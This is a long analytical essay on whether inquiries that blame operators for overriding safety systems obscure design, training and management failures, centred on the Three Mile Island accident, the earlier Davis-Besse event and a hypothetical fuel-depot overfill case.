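# Do operator-error verdicts in override disasters hide failures of design and organization?

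## What an operator-error verdict claims

An operator-error verdict names the actions of the people at the controls as the main cause of an accident. Inquiries reach such verdicts in aviation, nuclear power, chemical manufacture and many other industries. People dispute the verdict most when a safety system correctly starts a pump, closes a valve or tells a pilot to climb, but someone overrides it and a disaster follows. To override an automatic safety system is to stop, reduce, disable or disobey it, whether that turns out well or badly. Critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow and a later school of safety researchers who call their position the "new view" of human error, think the verdict ends the inquiry too early, because the operators were following instruments and training that other people had given them.

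The usual example is the accident of March 28, 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps came on automatically to force water into the reactor's cooling circuit, but the operators cut them back, and part of the core melted. In August 1979, Time's *Human error is to blame* reported that staff investigators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had concluded that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures could have prevented the serious consequences if the operators had let them work. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that autumn, accepted that the accident would have stayed minor if the emergency cooling had been left on, but denied that this identified the fundamental causes.

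### Three claims in one phrase

The two bodies could agree on the facts and still differ because "operator error" runs together at least three claims:

- a causal claim, that the operator's action was a necessary link in the chain and the accident would not have happened without it;
- a claim of blame, that the operator ought to have acted otherwise and deserves censure or punishment;
- a claim about reliability, that human judgment is worse than the automatic system and should give way to it.

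These claims are easy to confuse. The NRC's investigators had said what would have happened if the operators had acted differently, but the headline over their statement used the word "blame".

HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an everyday override that helps distinguish the three. A tanker driver at a depot expects to load 4,500 liters of fuel into a compartment, but the overfill protection trips and stops the loading at 3,400 liters. He checked the sight glasses before he began, so he suspects a faulty probe, and he may override the protection without checking further. The rest of the story is invented.

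Suppose that 1,100 liters remained from the last delivery, that a stained sight glass hid them, and that the depot's manual tells drivers to treat any stop below 4,000 liters as a probe fault. The driver overrides and fuel runs over the ground. Without the override there is no spill, so the causal claim is true. It is hard to blame him, though, since he checked what the depot told him to check and then did what the manual told him to do. Nor does the spill show that drivers judge worse than probes. Say that the protection trips 100 times a year at this depot, that dirty probes account for 90 of the trips, and that drivers rightly override all 90 and wrongly override one of the ten real ones. The drivers are right 99 times in 100 and the probes ten times. (The depot might still do well to forbid overrides. A needless stop costs a few minutes and a spill can cost a life. But that is an argument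 about the price of two kinds of wrong call, and the drivers remain the more accurate judges.)

In another version of the case, the driver never looks at the glasses and overrides because he wants to go home. The compartment happens to have room, and the probe really is faulty. Fuel does spill that evening, but from a cracked pipe on the far side of the yard. The driver deserves a reprimand, but his override did not cause the spill, and the depot's figures for drivers and probes are unchanged.

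The reliability claim can be true on its own, as at a depot with clean probes, where 95 trips in 100 are genuine and drivers who override are usually wrong. A driver there overrides one of the five false trips after a technician has tested the probe and confirmed in writing that it is dead. Again, a pipe cracks on the other side of the yard. Nothing that happened at the loading bay caused the spill, and nobody there did wrong, but the probes at that depot are still more reliable than the drivers.

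The causal claim is the easiest of the three to establish, but it shows less than people tend to think. In the case of the stained sight glass, the override was necessary for the spill, but so were the stain, the leftover fuel and the sentence in the manual. To call the override the *main* cause, an inquiry needs a further reason to rank it above the others, such as that it came last, was the most unusual event of the day, would have been the easiest thing to change, or was the most culpable. These reasons can pick out different causes, and the last one presents a judgment of blame as a finding about causation.

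According to *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, up to 80% of accidents may be at least partly attributable to people's actions or omissions. Those people include the ones who design, maintain and manage the plant, so this familiar statistic doesn't measure how often operators are at fault. The same guidance calls it short-sighted to blame the individual directly involved.

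Some NRC officials carefully distinguished cause from blame. At the NRC's *Briefing on Results of IE Investigation of TMI Incident* (1979), a public meeting on August 2, the head of the inspection office, Victor Stello, told the commissioners that the accident had been preventable with the equipment and procedures already in place. When a commissioner pressed him on the word "accident", he said he meant the damage to the core and the release of radioactive material; the original loss of coolant would probably have counted as an accident anyway. On the question of blame, Stello said that in many instances the plant's staff had acted as they did because they believed it was correct, and that he would weigh this heavily before imposing any penalty. He did not think a technical breach belonged on a list of violations if it had clearly been the safer course.

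### The sharp end, the blunt end and kinds of error

In safety researchers' terms, the driver works at the sharp end of the system, where people handle it directly. The blunt end consists of the designers, managers and regulators who set his working conditions, in this case whoever wrote the manual and whoever put off cleaning the probes. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, a medical article that summarizes the psychologist James Reason's scheme, puts nurses, pilots and engineers at the sharp end and administrators and governments at the blunt end. In Reason's scheme, failures at the sharp end are active, meaning that they affect safety immediately. Latent failures occur at the blunt end and weaken the organization's defenses, and the harm comes when an active failure combines with them. The stained sight glass and the 4,000-liter rule are latent conditions, which are weaknesses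 in design, training or organization that exist before an accident and help to cause it.

Wrong acts at the sharp end also differ among themselves. In its advice to companies, HSE separates errors from violations and then divides the errors. Applied to the driver, the categories come out like this:

- A slip is an action that does not go as planned. The driver reaches for the emergency stop and presses the override button next to it. (A lapse is the related case of forgetting a step, such as switching the protection back on after a test.)
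- A mistake goes exactly as planned, but the plan is wrong. He overrides because he believes that the compartment has room.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. He knows that he must measure the fuel level before overriding, and he skips it.

A slip can override a safety system, but the overrides that inquiries argue about are mostly mistakes or violations, because someone meant to stop the system. The right response depends on which type it was. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips, so better design has to make them rarer or less harmful; training on good procedures is the main protection against mistakes; and violations, which are usually well-meaning, are often a sign of badly designed equipment or a rule that people cannot work with. HSE adds that investigators often take mistakes that come from poor training for violations. Both look the same from outside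 and differ only in what the operator knew and believed, so an inquiry that only records departures from procedure will not distinguish them.

### What investigations and trials are for

Governments have tried to give the jobs of finding causes and assigning blame to separate institutions. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. Under its rules (2022), an investigation establishes the facts, conditions and circumstances, determines one or more probable causes, and leads to recommendations for preventing a similar accident. It has no opposing parties and does not aim to settle anyone's rights, liability or blame. Other federal agencies may take part in the investigation, but not in determining the probable cause.

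International aviation works on the same principle. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, governs accident investigations. Prevention is their "sole objective", as the annex is quoted in SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023). According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, published by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, a final report starts with factual information, including the history of the flight, followed by analysis, conclusions about causes and contributing factors, and safety recommendations.

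The Annex defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Neither implies fault or legal liability. The definitions don't settle whether an override, or the misleading gauge that prompted it, is a cause or a contributing factor, so the classification depends largely on the investigators' own sense of what matters.

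A criminal trial has a narrower job, which is to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular offense. The prosecution must prove the act and, for most serious offenses, a guilty state of mind or a degree of negligence, in many countries beyond reasonable doubt. A misleading gauge matters to the court if it bears on the defendant's guilt, but the court doesn't have to recommend a better one. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) therefore requires states to keep any proceedings that apportion blame separate from the safety investigation. The two may not concern the same events. BTW Media notes that a corporate criminal plea after Three Mile Island was about the reporting of leak tests before the accident.

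This separation may not hold in practice. IFALPA argues in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of a long report that journalists read, and that the public takes the word as an accusation whatever its official definition. The federation wants to replace it with "contributing factors", and lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators never used the word or have given it up. Pilots have an obvious interest in this change, and the paper offers no data on how readers interpret the word, but the headline of August 1979 shows that the worry has some basis.

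Some inquiries, such as the NRC staff report on Three Mile Island, fit neither model. The regulator's enforcement office produced the report. Fourteen investigators worked on it for four months and conducted more than 200 interviews, but they studied only the actions of Metropolitan Edison, the company running the plant. Stello reminded the commissioners that others would have to examine the designers, the suppliers and the regulators. His colleague Moseley warned them that the picture would be unbalanced, since investigators look for what went wrong. The report listed 36 potential breaches, and the office then fined the company for seventeen.

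In November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1979), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, objected that such a narrow scope tended to produce a catalog of violations that gave little recognition to what else had contributed to the operators' errors. The committee asked whether an operator who uses his best judgment and knowingly departs from a confusing or incorrect procedure is "guilty of a violation". It thought that treating him as guilty would be the wrong way for a regulator to protect the public, because no written procedure can cover every possible sequence of events.

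This objection was mainly about blame, but it also complicates the causal claim. Stello had said that the operators could have prevented the damage by following the plant's procedures, such as the one for falling coolant pressure. The committee considered one of the relevant emergency procedures confusing for this kind of accident and another unacceptable. When procedures do not clearly lead to the right action, it is harder to say what the operators would have done if they had followed them.

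More investigators would not have solved the problem of scope. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues that, in general, investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen shape their method of analysis, and through it their results.

### What would count as evidence

Critics charge that operator-error verdicts hide failures of design and organization. An inquiry that keeps looking will find some flaw in a plant's design or its operators' training, so finding one proves little. The critics need to show that latent conditions made a difference, meaning that with a better gauge or a clearer manual the same people would probably have acted rightly.

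A motive for blaming operators is also weak evidence that the verdict is wrong. *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* (Meshkati, 1991) quotes Perrow's argument that operators are the most convenient culprits. A faulty design means shutdowns and refits, and a management failure threatens the people in charge, but an operator's error lets everything go on as before, perhaps with some extra training. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such verdicts, but a convenient verdict can still be correct, and operators and their unions have their own interests.

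Several kinds of finding would give the critique real support:

- The instruments, procedures and training that the operators had at the time pointed towards the override.
- Other competent people with the same equipment and training did the same thing, in earlier incidents or in a simulator.
- Someone at the blunt end knew of the danger beforehand and did not act on it.
- Later investigators, with more information or a wider scope, moved the main cause from the operators to the design. (This counts for less if the later inquiry had political reasons of its own.)
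- Accidents of the same type became rarer after a change in equipment or training, with the same sort of people at the controls.

Experiments are also relevant if they show that people who know the outcome of an event judge those involved more harshly than people who do not.

The critique would be weaker if the operators had a clear and correct indication, the training to understand it and the time to act on it, especially if other crews in the same position had obeyed the system and come to no harm. It would also be weaker if the operators had understood a rule and the reason for it but broken it for convenience, without pressure from anyone. Redesigns that left the accident rate unchanged would weaken it too. None of this evidence, on either side, does much to support the claim that human judgment is less reliable than the machine. To support that claim, someone would have to count the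 overrides that prevented harm, and these seldom produce an accident to investigate.

A report that sets out design faults beside the operator's action does not hide them, even if newspapers print only half of its findings. The President's Commission blamed both the operators and the system they worked in. It called inappropriate operator action the "major factor" in turning an incident into a serious accident. In the same paragraph it listed deficient training, unclear procedures, lessons that organizations had failed to learn and a poorly designed control room, and it concluded that an accident like this one had been "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error explained this particular case.

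## Three Mile Island: what the operators saw, were taught and did

Investigators know the course of the accident unusually well, partly by luck. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which supplied the reactor, had attached a data recorder to the plant for its start-up and never removed it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) could time the first few minutes almost to the second using the recordings and the testimony of the men in the control room. Few dispute what happened, but people disagree about how the operators could reasonably have interpreted it.

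### The plant

The accident happened in the station's second unit, TMI-2, a pressurized water reactor. Its nuclear core heated water in a closed loop, the cooling circuit, and large pumps pushed that water through two steam generators. There it heated a separate loop of feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove a turbine. The water in the cooling circuit was hotter than the feedwater but stayed liquid because the plant kept it under pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi).

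A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling circuit, controlled the circuit's pressure. It usually held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Operators could raise or lower the pressure by heating or cooling the water in the tank. On top of the tank was the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV), which released steam when the pressure was too high. Its discharge ran down a pipe to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the concrete structure around the reactor. If the PORV failed to close, operators could stop the flow with a backup called the block valve.

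The core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. At TMI-2 this decay heat was at first about 6% of the heat produced at full power, enough to ruin the core if the water around it boiled away. To prevent that, the plant had high-pressure injection (HPI), a set of emergency pumps that started automatically and could force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling circuit.

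### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with the reactor at 97% power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. A maintenance crew had been clearing clogged resin from a machine that purifies the feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that operate its valves. Within two seconds the safety system shut down the turbine. The cooling circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its water expanded, the pressure rose to 2,255 psi and the PORV opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor scrammed, meaning its control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

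So far the plant had worked as designed. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the PORV should have closed, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes.

Four men had to deal with the early stages of the accident. William Zewe was the shift supervisor for both of the station's reactors, Fred Scheimann was the foreman for TMI-2, and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were the control room operators. They switched on a pump to add water, since coolant shrinks as it cools. One of them noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but he missed two lights showing that a closed valve was blocking the water in each line. After a minute and 45 seconds, the steam generators boiled dry.

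Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and HPI came on. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut down one of its two pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operator-error verdicts rest on this override. Frederick later testified that the water level in the pressurizer had been rising so fast that he thought HPI was excessive and would soon fill the whole system. The operators then also began to drain water through piping called the let-down system.

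Eight minutes into the accident, someone realized that the steam generators were getting no water. Faust checked the lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. The President's Commission could not establish who had closed them. It concluded that the eight-minute delay did not significantly affect the outcome, except by distracting the crew.

In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons left the cooling circuit through the PORV and the let-down system. That was over a third of the circuit's capacity, lost at an average of 320 gallons a minute. HPI at full flow would have put back about three times as much, but the flow Frederick left running fell short of that average loss by more than 200 gallons a minute. The average is crude, since the leak varied with the pressure and the operators drained some of the water. The Commission found that without the cut in HPI, the core would have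 escaped damage even with the PORV stuck open.

### Why the level rose while the water ran out

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. They inferred how much water the circuit held from the level in the pressurizer. This works as long as the pressurizer is the only place with steam in it, because the rest of the circuit is then full and any water added or lost changes the pressurizer level.

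The pressurizer level rose for several reasons in succession. At 48 seconds it began to climb because the operators were pumping in more water than the PORV was letting out. After the steam generators boiled dry, the remaining coolant heated up and expanded, which pushed the level higher. Up to this point the level was a fair guide to how much water was in the system. Then, five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor started to boil. The steam took up far more room than the water it came from and pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, where the open PORV was relieving pressure at the top. The level therefore kept rising while the system was losing water.

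Pressure and temperature readings, together with a steam table, show whether the water was boiling. Water boils at 212°F at atmospheric pressure and at higher temperatures under higher pressure. Steam tables list the boiling point, which engineers call the saturation temperature, for each pressure. At the plant's normal 2,155 psi, it is about 647°F. According to a chronology that the NRC issued soon after the accident, the cooling circuit settled at about 1,015 psi and 550°F between 20 and 60 minutes in.

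- The pressure gauge measures pressure above that of the atmosphere, so one adds 14.7 psi to get the absolute pressure, which comes to about 1,030 psi.
- According to the steam tables, water at that pressure boils at about 548°F.
- The water was at about 550°F. Allowing for rounding in both readings, it was at its boiling point, and the circuit contained a mixture of water and steam.

At normal operating pressure, water at 550°F would have been almost 100 degrees below its boiling point. At 1,030 psi, a pound of steam takes up about twenty times as much space as a pound of water, so a modest amount of boiling can push a lot of water into the pressurizer.

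Neither reading looks alarming by itself. The pressure was low, but 550°F is slightly below the circuit's temperature at full power. An operator would have had to check both readings together against the table, and no instrument in the control room did this for him.

### The next two hours

George Kunder, TMI-2's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m., after being told by telephone to expect an ordinary shutdown. He found the pressurizer level above its normal range and the pressure low. He had never seen that combination; in his experience, the two had always moved together.

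Shortly after 5:00 the four main pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and piping, and followed their training by shutting down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. That ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about 6:00 the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, had ruptured in at least a few rods, and by 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core.

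The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22, and accounts of why differ. Leland Rogers, B&W's representative at the site, remembered asking about the valve during a telephone conference shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

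This stopped the leak but did not refill the reactor. For almost another hour nobody turned HPI back up, and the President's Commission found no explanation for the delay. Meanwhile as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was out of the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. HPI came back on at about 7:20, at first for only 18 minutes. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactivity, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health. But the accident wrecked the core and cost over a billion dollars.

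### The light and the alarms

A light on the control panel was a large part of why the PORV stayed open. An automatic control opened the valve by supplying power and signaled it to close by cutting the power. When the light showed that the power was off, the operators assumed the valve had closed. But the light was wired to the signal, not to the valve, so it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed, half closed or not moved at all.

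The company had added the light after the PORV stuck open at TMI-2 about a year earlier. It correctly saw that operators needed to know about the valve, but the light it installed gave a false reading whenever the valve stuck open. Without the light, the crew might have looked for other evidence sooner.

The emergency feedwater valves help us judge whether the operators would have acted rightly with a better PORV indicator, because those valves did have lights that showed their position. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. After eight minutes Faust noticed that the valves were closed and immediately opened them. So even an accurate light can go unnoticed in the first minutes of an emergency. But the operators did look at the PORV light and rely on it, and there is no reason to think they would have ignored it if it had shown that the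 valve was open.

They were reading it among more than 100 alarms that went off within minutes, and they had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in that room, so many would have been familiar. Faust told the President's Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some of the useful indicators were on the back of the control panel, out of sight from the operators' positions. Other instruments went off their scales. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed, which lost part of the record.

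The operators had both too much information and too little, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* attributes the accident only to the shortage. They had a hundred alarms, most of them of little use, and no display of whether the water was boiling or how much was left in the reactor. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms during design but never resolved it, and had never systematically checked how the control room would work in a serious accident.

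### "Going solid" and the training behind it

Operators at TMI-2 had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water, which they called "going solid". Steam at the top of the pressurizer acts as a cushion because it compresses easily and absorbs small changes in the volume of the water. Water hardly compresses at all, so without the steam, a little extra water or heat can raise the pressure sharply, which makes it hard to control and might damage the system.

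This advice is sound for normal running and for many disturbances, but it was bad during a leak from the top of the pressurizer, when the level could be high while the reactor was emptying and overfilling was much the smaller danger. Frederick's decision at four and a half minutes was therefore a mistake in HSE's terms, because he misunderstood the state of the plant. He had not lapsed in attention or departed from what he had learned.

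His training gave him little chance of understanding the situation better. B&W ran part of it on a simulator, a working replica of a control console. Before the accident, the simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure. The simulator training also did not prepare operators for several independent failures at once. The operators had a general idea of saturation but had never been trained specifically in its dangers to the core, although the operating company, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), believed that the water had reached saturation in an incident a year earlier. B&W's instructors did not know exactly which operating procedures the plant was using.

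Met Ed's candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations, and the company's training program met the NRC's standard. Part of the problem was the standard itself, which allowed a candidate to fail the section on emergency procedures and equipment and still qualify if his average was high enough. These results don't show what another crew would have done that morning, but they make it hard to argue that the company had chosen four unusually weak operators.

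The written procedures were also defective. The one for a stuck-open PORV did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant included Met Ed's misreading of a B&W analysis of small leaks. The President's Commission considered the relevant procedures at the least very confusing and thought they could be read as calling for the wrong actions the operators took.

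*Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, written by a nuclear engineer on the Commission, points out a more basic gap in the procedures, which gave operators no step-by-step way to diagnose a problem from the control room readings. The plant expected its operators to follow written procedures closely, but they had no procedure for working out which one applied.

### The evidence that the operators had

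The case against the operators is much stronger for the two hours after Frederick cut back HPI than for the cutback itself. They had many signs of a leak, and each had an innocent explanation, but those explanations became less plausible as the morning went on.

The low pressure was the most important sign. After HPI came on, the pressure kept falling while the temperature stayed constant, and the President's Commission thought that this should have clearly alerted the crew to a loss of coolant. The operators noticed the low pressure, but the pressurizer level was high, which seemed to rule out a shortage of water, and they had been trained to put the level first. Their choice is understandable, since the two readings had never conflicted before. It is harder to defend leaving the conflict unexplained for so long, because a plant with too much water should not have had low pressure.

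The temperature of the PORV's discharge pipe was evidence that the valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F in this pipe as a sign of an open PORV, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F that morning, and the recorded data go as high as 285°F. He discounted the readings for two reasons. The PORV or a neighboring valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and he had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He also knew that the PORV had opened at the start of the disturbance, as it should have, so he expected the pipe to be hot and to take a while to cool.

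Both reasons were reasonable at 4:10. By 5:10 the second was much weaker, because a pipe that had been cooling for an hour should have been much cooler than this one was. Zewe's defense is that nobody had given the operators adequate information on how hot the pipe would get after the valve opened, or presumably on how quickly it would cool. That helps explain why no particular reading struck him as impossible, but not why the crew didn't close the block valve as a precaution, which would have had little downside and could have been reversed.

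The older leak also counts against the plant. The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, and under Met Ed's own procedure the block valve should have been closed throughout that time. If it had been closed on March 28, the PORV could not have drained the cooling circuit. Leaving it open also led the operators to see a hot discharge pipe as normal, so they no longer took the reading as a warning. The Commission listed this as a management failing. But the operators could read the procedure too, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had hidden the temperatures from them.

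Water was also collecting where none should have been. At 4:11 an alarm signaled a high level in the sump, the pit that collects water at the bottom of the containment building. Four minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst and more water spilled onto the floor. Someone in the neighboring auxiliary building called to report that an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump, and Frederick got the same reading from the control room computer. He recommended switching off the sump pumps because he did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump water outside that might be radioactive. The pumps stopped at about 4:39.

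The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the operators did not ask where all this water was coming from. This is slightly unfair to Frederick, whose precaution only makes sense if he had noticed that he could not account for the water. But he and the others treated it as a separate problem. When heat and steam raised the temperature and pressure inside the containment building, they treated that separately too, and turned on the building's cooling equipment and fans. The President's Commission concluded that their failure to connect these conditions with a leak indicated a severe deficiency in training.

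Two further signs were harder to interpret. Instruments that count neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction, began to show higher counts than they should have for a reactor that had shut down. The Commission dates this to 4:20 and the Union of Concerned Scientists to about 4:39. The detectors were outside the reactor vessel, and more neutrons reached them as the vessel lost water. The operators did not understand the readings. When the main pumps began to shake after 5:00, the crew correctly treated this as a threat to the pumps but did not realize that they were shaking because the water had turned partly to steam.

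Each sign had an explanation when taken alone, and the plant's management was responsible for several of those explanations. The operators' error was to accept a separate one for each sign. A single open valve accounted for the low pressure, the hot pipe, the burst disc and the water on the floor, and the operators could have tested for it within minutes by closing the block valve.

How much of this should count against the four men depends on whether others in their position would have done better. If Frederick's first account is right, a supervisor who arrived fresh from outside suggested closing the valve soon after he came in, which looks as though the crew had become stuck in their first interpretation of events. An earlier crew had also got free of it. In September 1977 operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a B&W reactor, had likewise interrupted HPI during a leak through a stuck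 PORV, but the shift supervisor there, Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, is credited with a sudden insight about twenty minutes in. (That reactor was at only 9% power.)

Newcomers could evidently see the answer, but most of them did not. Kunder was in the control room for more than an hour and a half before the block valve was closed. The others then left HPI low for most of another hour, and several senior people had arrived by the end of that time. The NRC's specialists, without a hundred alarms going off around them, needed about two days to understand how serious the accident was.

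### The verdicts

The clearest operator-error verdict is in *Investigation into the March 28, 1979, Three Mile Island accident* (NUREG-0600, 1979), a staff report by the NRC's inspection office. According to the President's Commission, the office concluded unequivocally that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. Time reported that the investigators faulted the operators for paying "undue attention" to the danger of overfilling and for refusing to believe instruments that showed the core getting dangerously hot. The *TMI chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, lists the recommended fine on Met Ed as $155,000, the legal maximum.

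According to the President's Commission, the operators did not know for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, so they did not think the loss-of-coolant procedure was relevant. Saying they should have followed it therefore assumes that they should have made the diagnosis, which is the question at issue. The Commission also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading on this point.

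The NRC's instructions after the accident show how hard it was to write a clear rule. It first ordered operators never to override an automatic safety system, and to run HPI regardless of the reactor's pressure and temperature limits, but it soon modified the order. On April 5 it told plants with B&W reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running if HPI came on while the pumps were operating. On July 26 it told them to shut the pumps down instead. In August the inspection office listed the Three Mile Island operators' failure to shut down their pumps sooner as a potential breach, although the NRC had itself advised keeping pumps running a week after the accident.

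None of this refutes the causal claim, which the President's Commission accepted. Its preface called the inappropriate actions of those operating and supervising the plant the "major cause", a slightly stronger phrase than the "major factor" in its conclusion. The Commission objected only that the causal claim did not identify the fundamental causes.

These positions are compatible if "major" and "fundamental" describe different kinds of cause. The operators' action was major because it turned a minor event into a serious one. The Commission's fundamental causes were the conditions that would keep producing such actions with different people at the controls, including the failure to pass on a B&W engineer's written warning 13 months before the accident. The Commission called the basic problems "people-related", but it meant managers and regulators as well as operators.

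A 1974 government risk study gave some support to the Commission's belief that such an accident was bound to happen eventually. The study found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could have the same consequences. The Commission said that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident of this type within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. This is evidence against treating the accident as a freak event caused by four unusually careless men, though it doesn't show that the accident was inevitable.

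Some of the Commission's members added separate views, many of them about where to build reactors, whether to pause construction permits, and how the news media had behaved. Pigford's came closest to the operator-error verdict. He worried that the emphasis on people had obscured how well the equipment performed. He wrote that the accident would have been minor, despite the stuck valve, without the "very crucial errors" of operators and supervisors, and that even a meltdown would not have breached the containment building. But he also described the operators' training as insufficient and counted the lack of diagnostic procedures among the significant causes. He objected to the finding that the instruments had too narrow a range, since they could measure enough to diagnose the accident, but the control room displayed only part of that range, and in some ways displayed it badly.

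Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, criticized Met Ed, which he thought had not been qualified to run the plant. He also suspected that other utilities were no better. Russell Peterson, the president of the National Audubon Society, thought that the complexity of nuclear plants combined with normal human shortcomings would lead to a much worse accident somewhere. Perrow later developed a similar idea into a theory.

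The NRC also set up a Special Inquiry Group under an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. The group accepted that human error had played a part. A study done for it and published by the NRC examined how far control room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors, which was a wider question than the inspection office had asked. In its own report, the group concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than equipment.

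People had interests in all of these verdicts. Time observed that the inspection office's report would be some comfort to the companies that design and build reactors. Met Ed, which had trained the operators and would have to pay for the accident, was showing visitors a film that blamed a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. The film was self-serving but closer to what most of the inquiries eventually found.

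*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared eight of the investigations and found them generally consistent, although some went much deeper than others. Most of the investigators attributed the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The report added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

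## The warnings that never reached the operators

Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, engineers at the reactor's supplier, the regulator and another utility had each described the mistake the crew would make. Much of what they knew came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a crew had shut off high-pressure injection (HPI), which supplies emergency cooling water, eighteen months earlier without serious consequences.

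### Davis-Besse, September 24, 1977

Davis-Besse was a new plant, and its reactor was running at only 9% power when the event began. According to the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, a false signal tripped an automatic protection system, which closed a valve and cut off the main feedwater to one of the two steam generators. The system was a late addition to the plant, meant to detect broken steam and feedwater pipes. The cooling circuit heated up, and the PORV opened and failed to close. Over about 21 minutes, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi.

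HPI came on, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the crew turned HPI off. Derivan writes that five licensed operators took part in that decision or went along with it, and none objected.

Derivan found the leak by thinking beyond his training, but the crew still went by the level gauge, as they had been trained to, when they restarted HPI. Derivan had noticed that the pressure had stopped falling and wondered why. Other problems kept pulling him away, but about twenty minutes in he considered the pressure and the level together, realized that the system was leaking steam from the top of the pressurizer, and had the block valve closed. He says the crew remained reluctant to restart HPI even after they knew why the level gauge had gone off its scale, purely because the level was high. According to a B&W manager's later analysis, they restarted it 20 to 30 minutes after stopping it, when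 the level collapsed.

This may also help explain why the crew at Three Mile Island left HPI low for most of another hour after closing the block valve. Finding a leak and deciding to refill the system were separate steps at both plants.

The core at Davis-Besse survived because it produced little decay heat and because the valve was open for about 20 minutes, against 142 at Three Mile Island. Decay heat is roughly proportional to the power at which a reactor has been running, so Davis-Besse, at 9% power, had less than a tenth as much as Three Mile Island, at 97%. The fuel at Davis-Besse was also nearly new, which reduced the heat further.

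The low power probably explains only part of the difference. TMI-2 was running at more than ten times the power, yet its core stayed covered for about two hours with the valve open and HPI cut back. This suggests that a crew at full power who closed the valve after 20 minutes and then refilled the system would probably have saved their core too. The low power gave Derivan's crew a large margin, but they needed little of it because he diagnosed the problem early.

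### The warning inside Babcock & Wilcox

Joseph Kelly was the first B&W engineer to raise the matter, in a memo to several managers on November 1, 1977. He noted that the Davis-Besse operator had stopped HPI when the level began to recover, regardless of the pressure, and he suggested guidelines for the company's customers. Derivan, who has studied the memo, thinks Kelly put it too softly. Kelly was writing to people above him, so he asked for their "thoughts" rather than a decision. He also did not explain that the level had behaved in a way nobody expected.

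The reply came nine days later from Frank Walters, who worked in the department that served operating plants. Walters had talked to B&W's training staff, and he answered that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly given how B&W had trained them. He and the training staff both assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. He also asked, sarcastically, whether Kelly wanted a "hydro" every time HPI came on. (A hydrostatic test fills a system completely with water and pressurizes it to check its strength.)

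Walters's reply is better evidence about the training than anything the operators said after the core melted in 1979. By then they had an obvious motive for saying that they did what they were taught. Walters replied in November 1977, when nobody needed an excuse. He did have a reason to defend his company's training, but in defending it he agreed that it led to the action, which he saw nothing wrong with.

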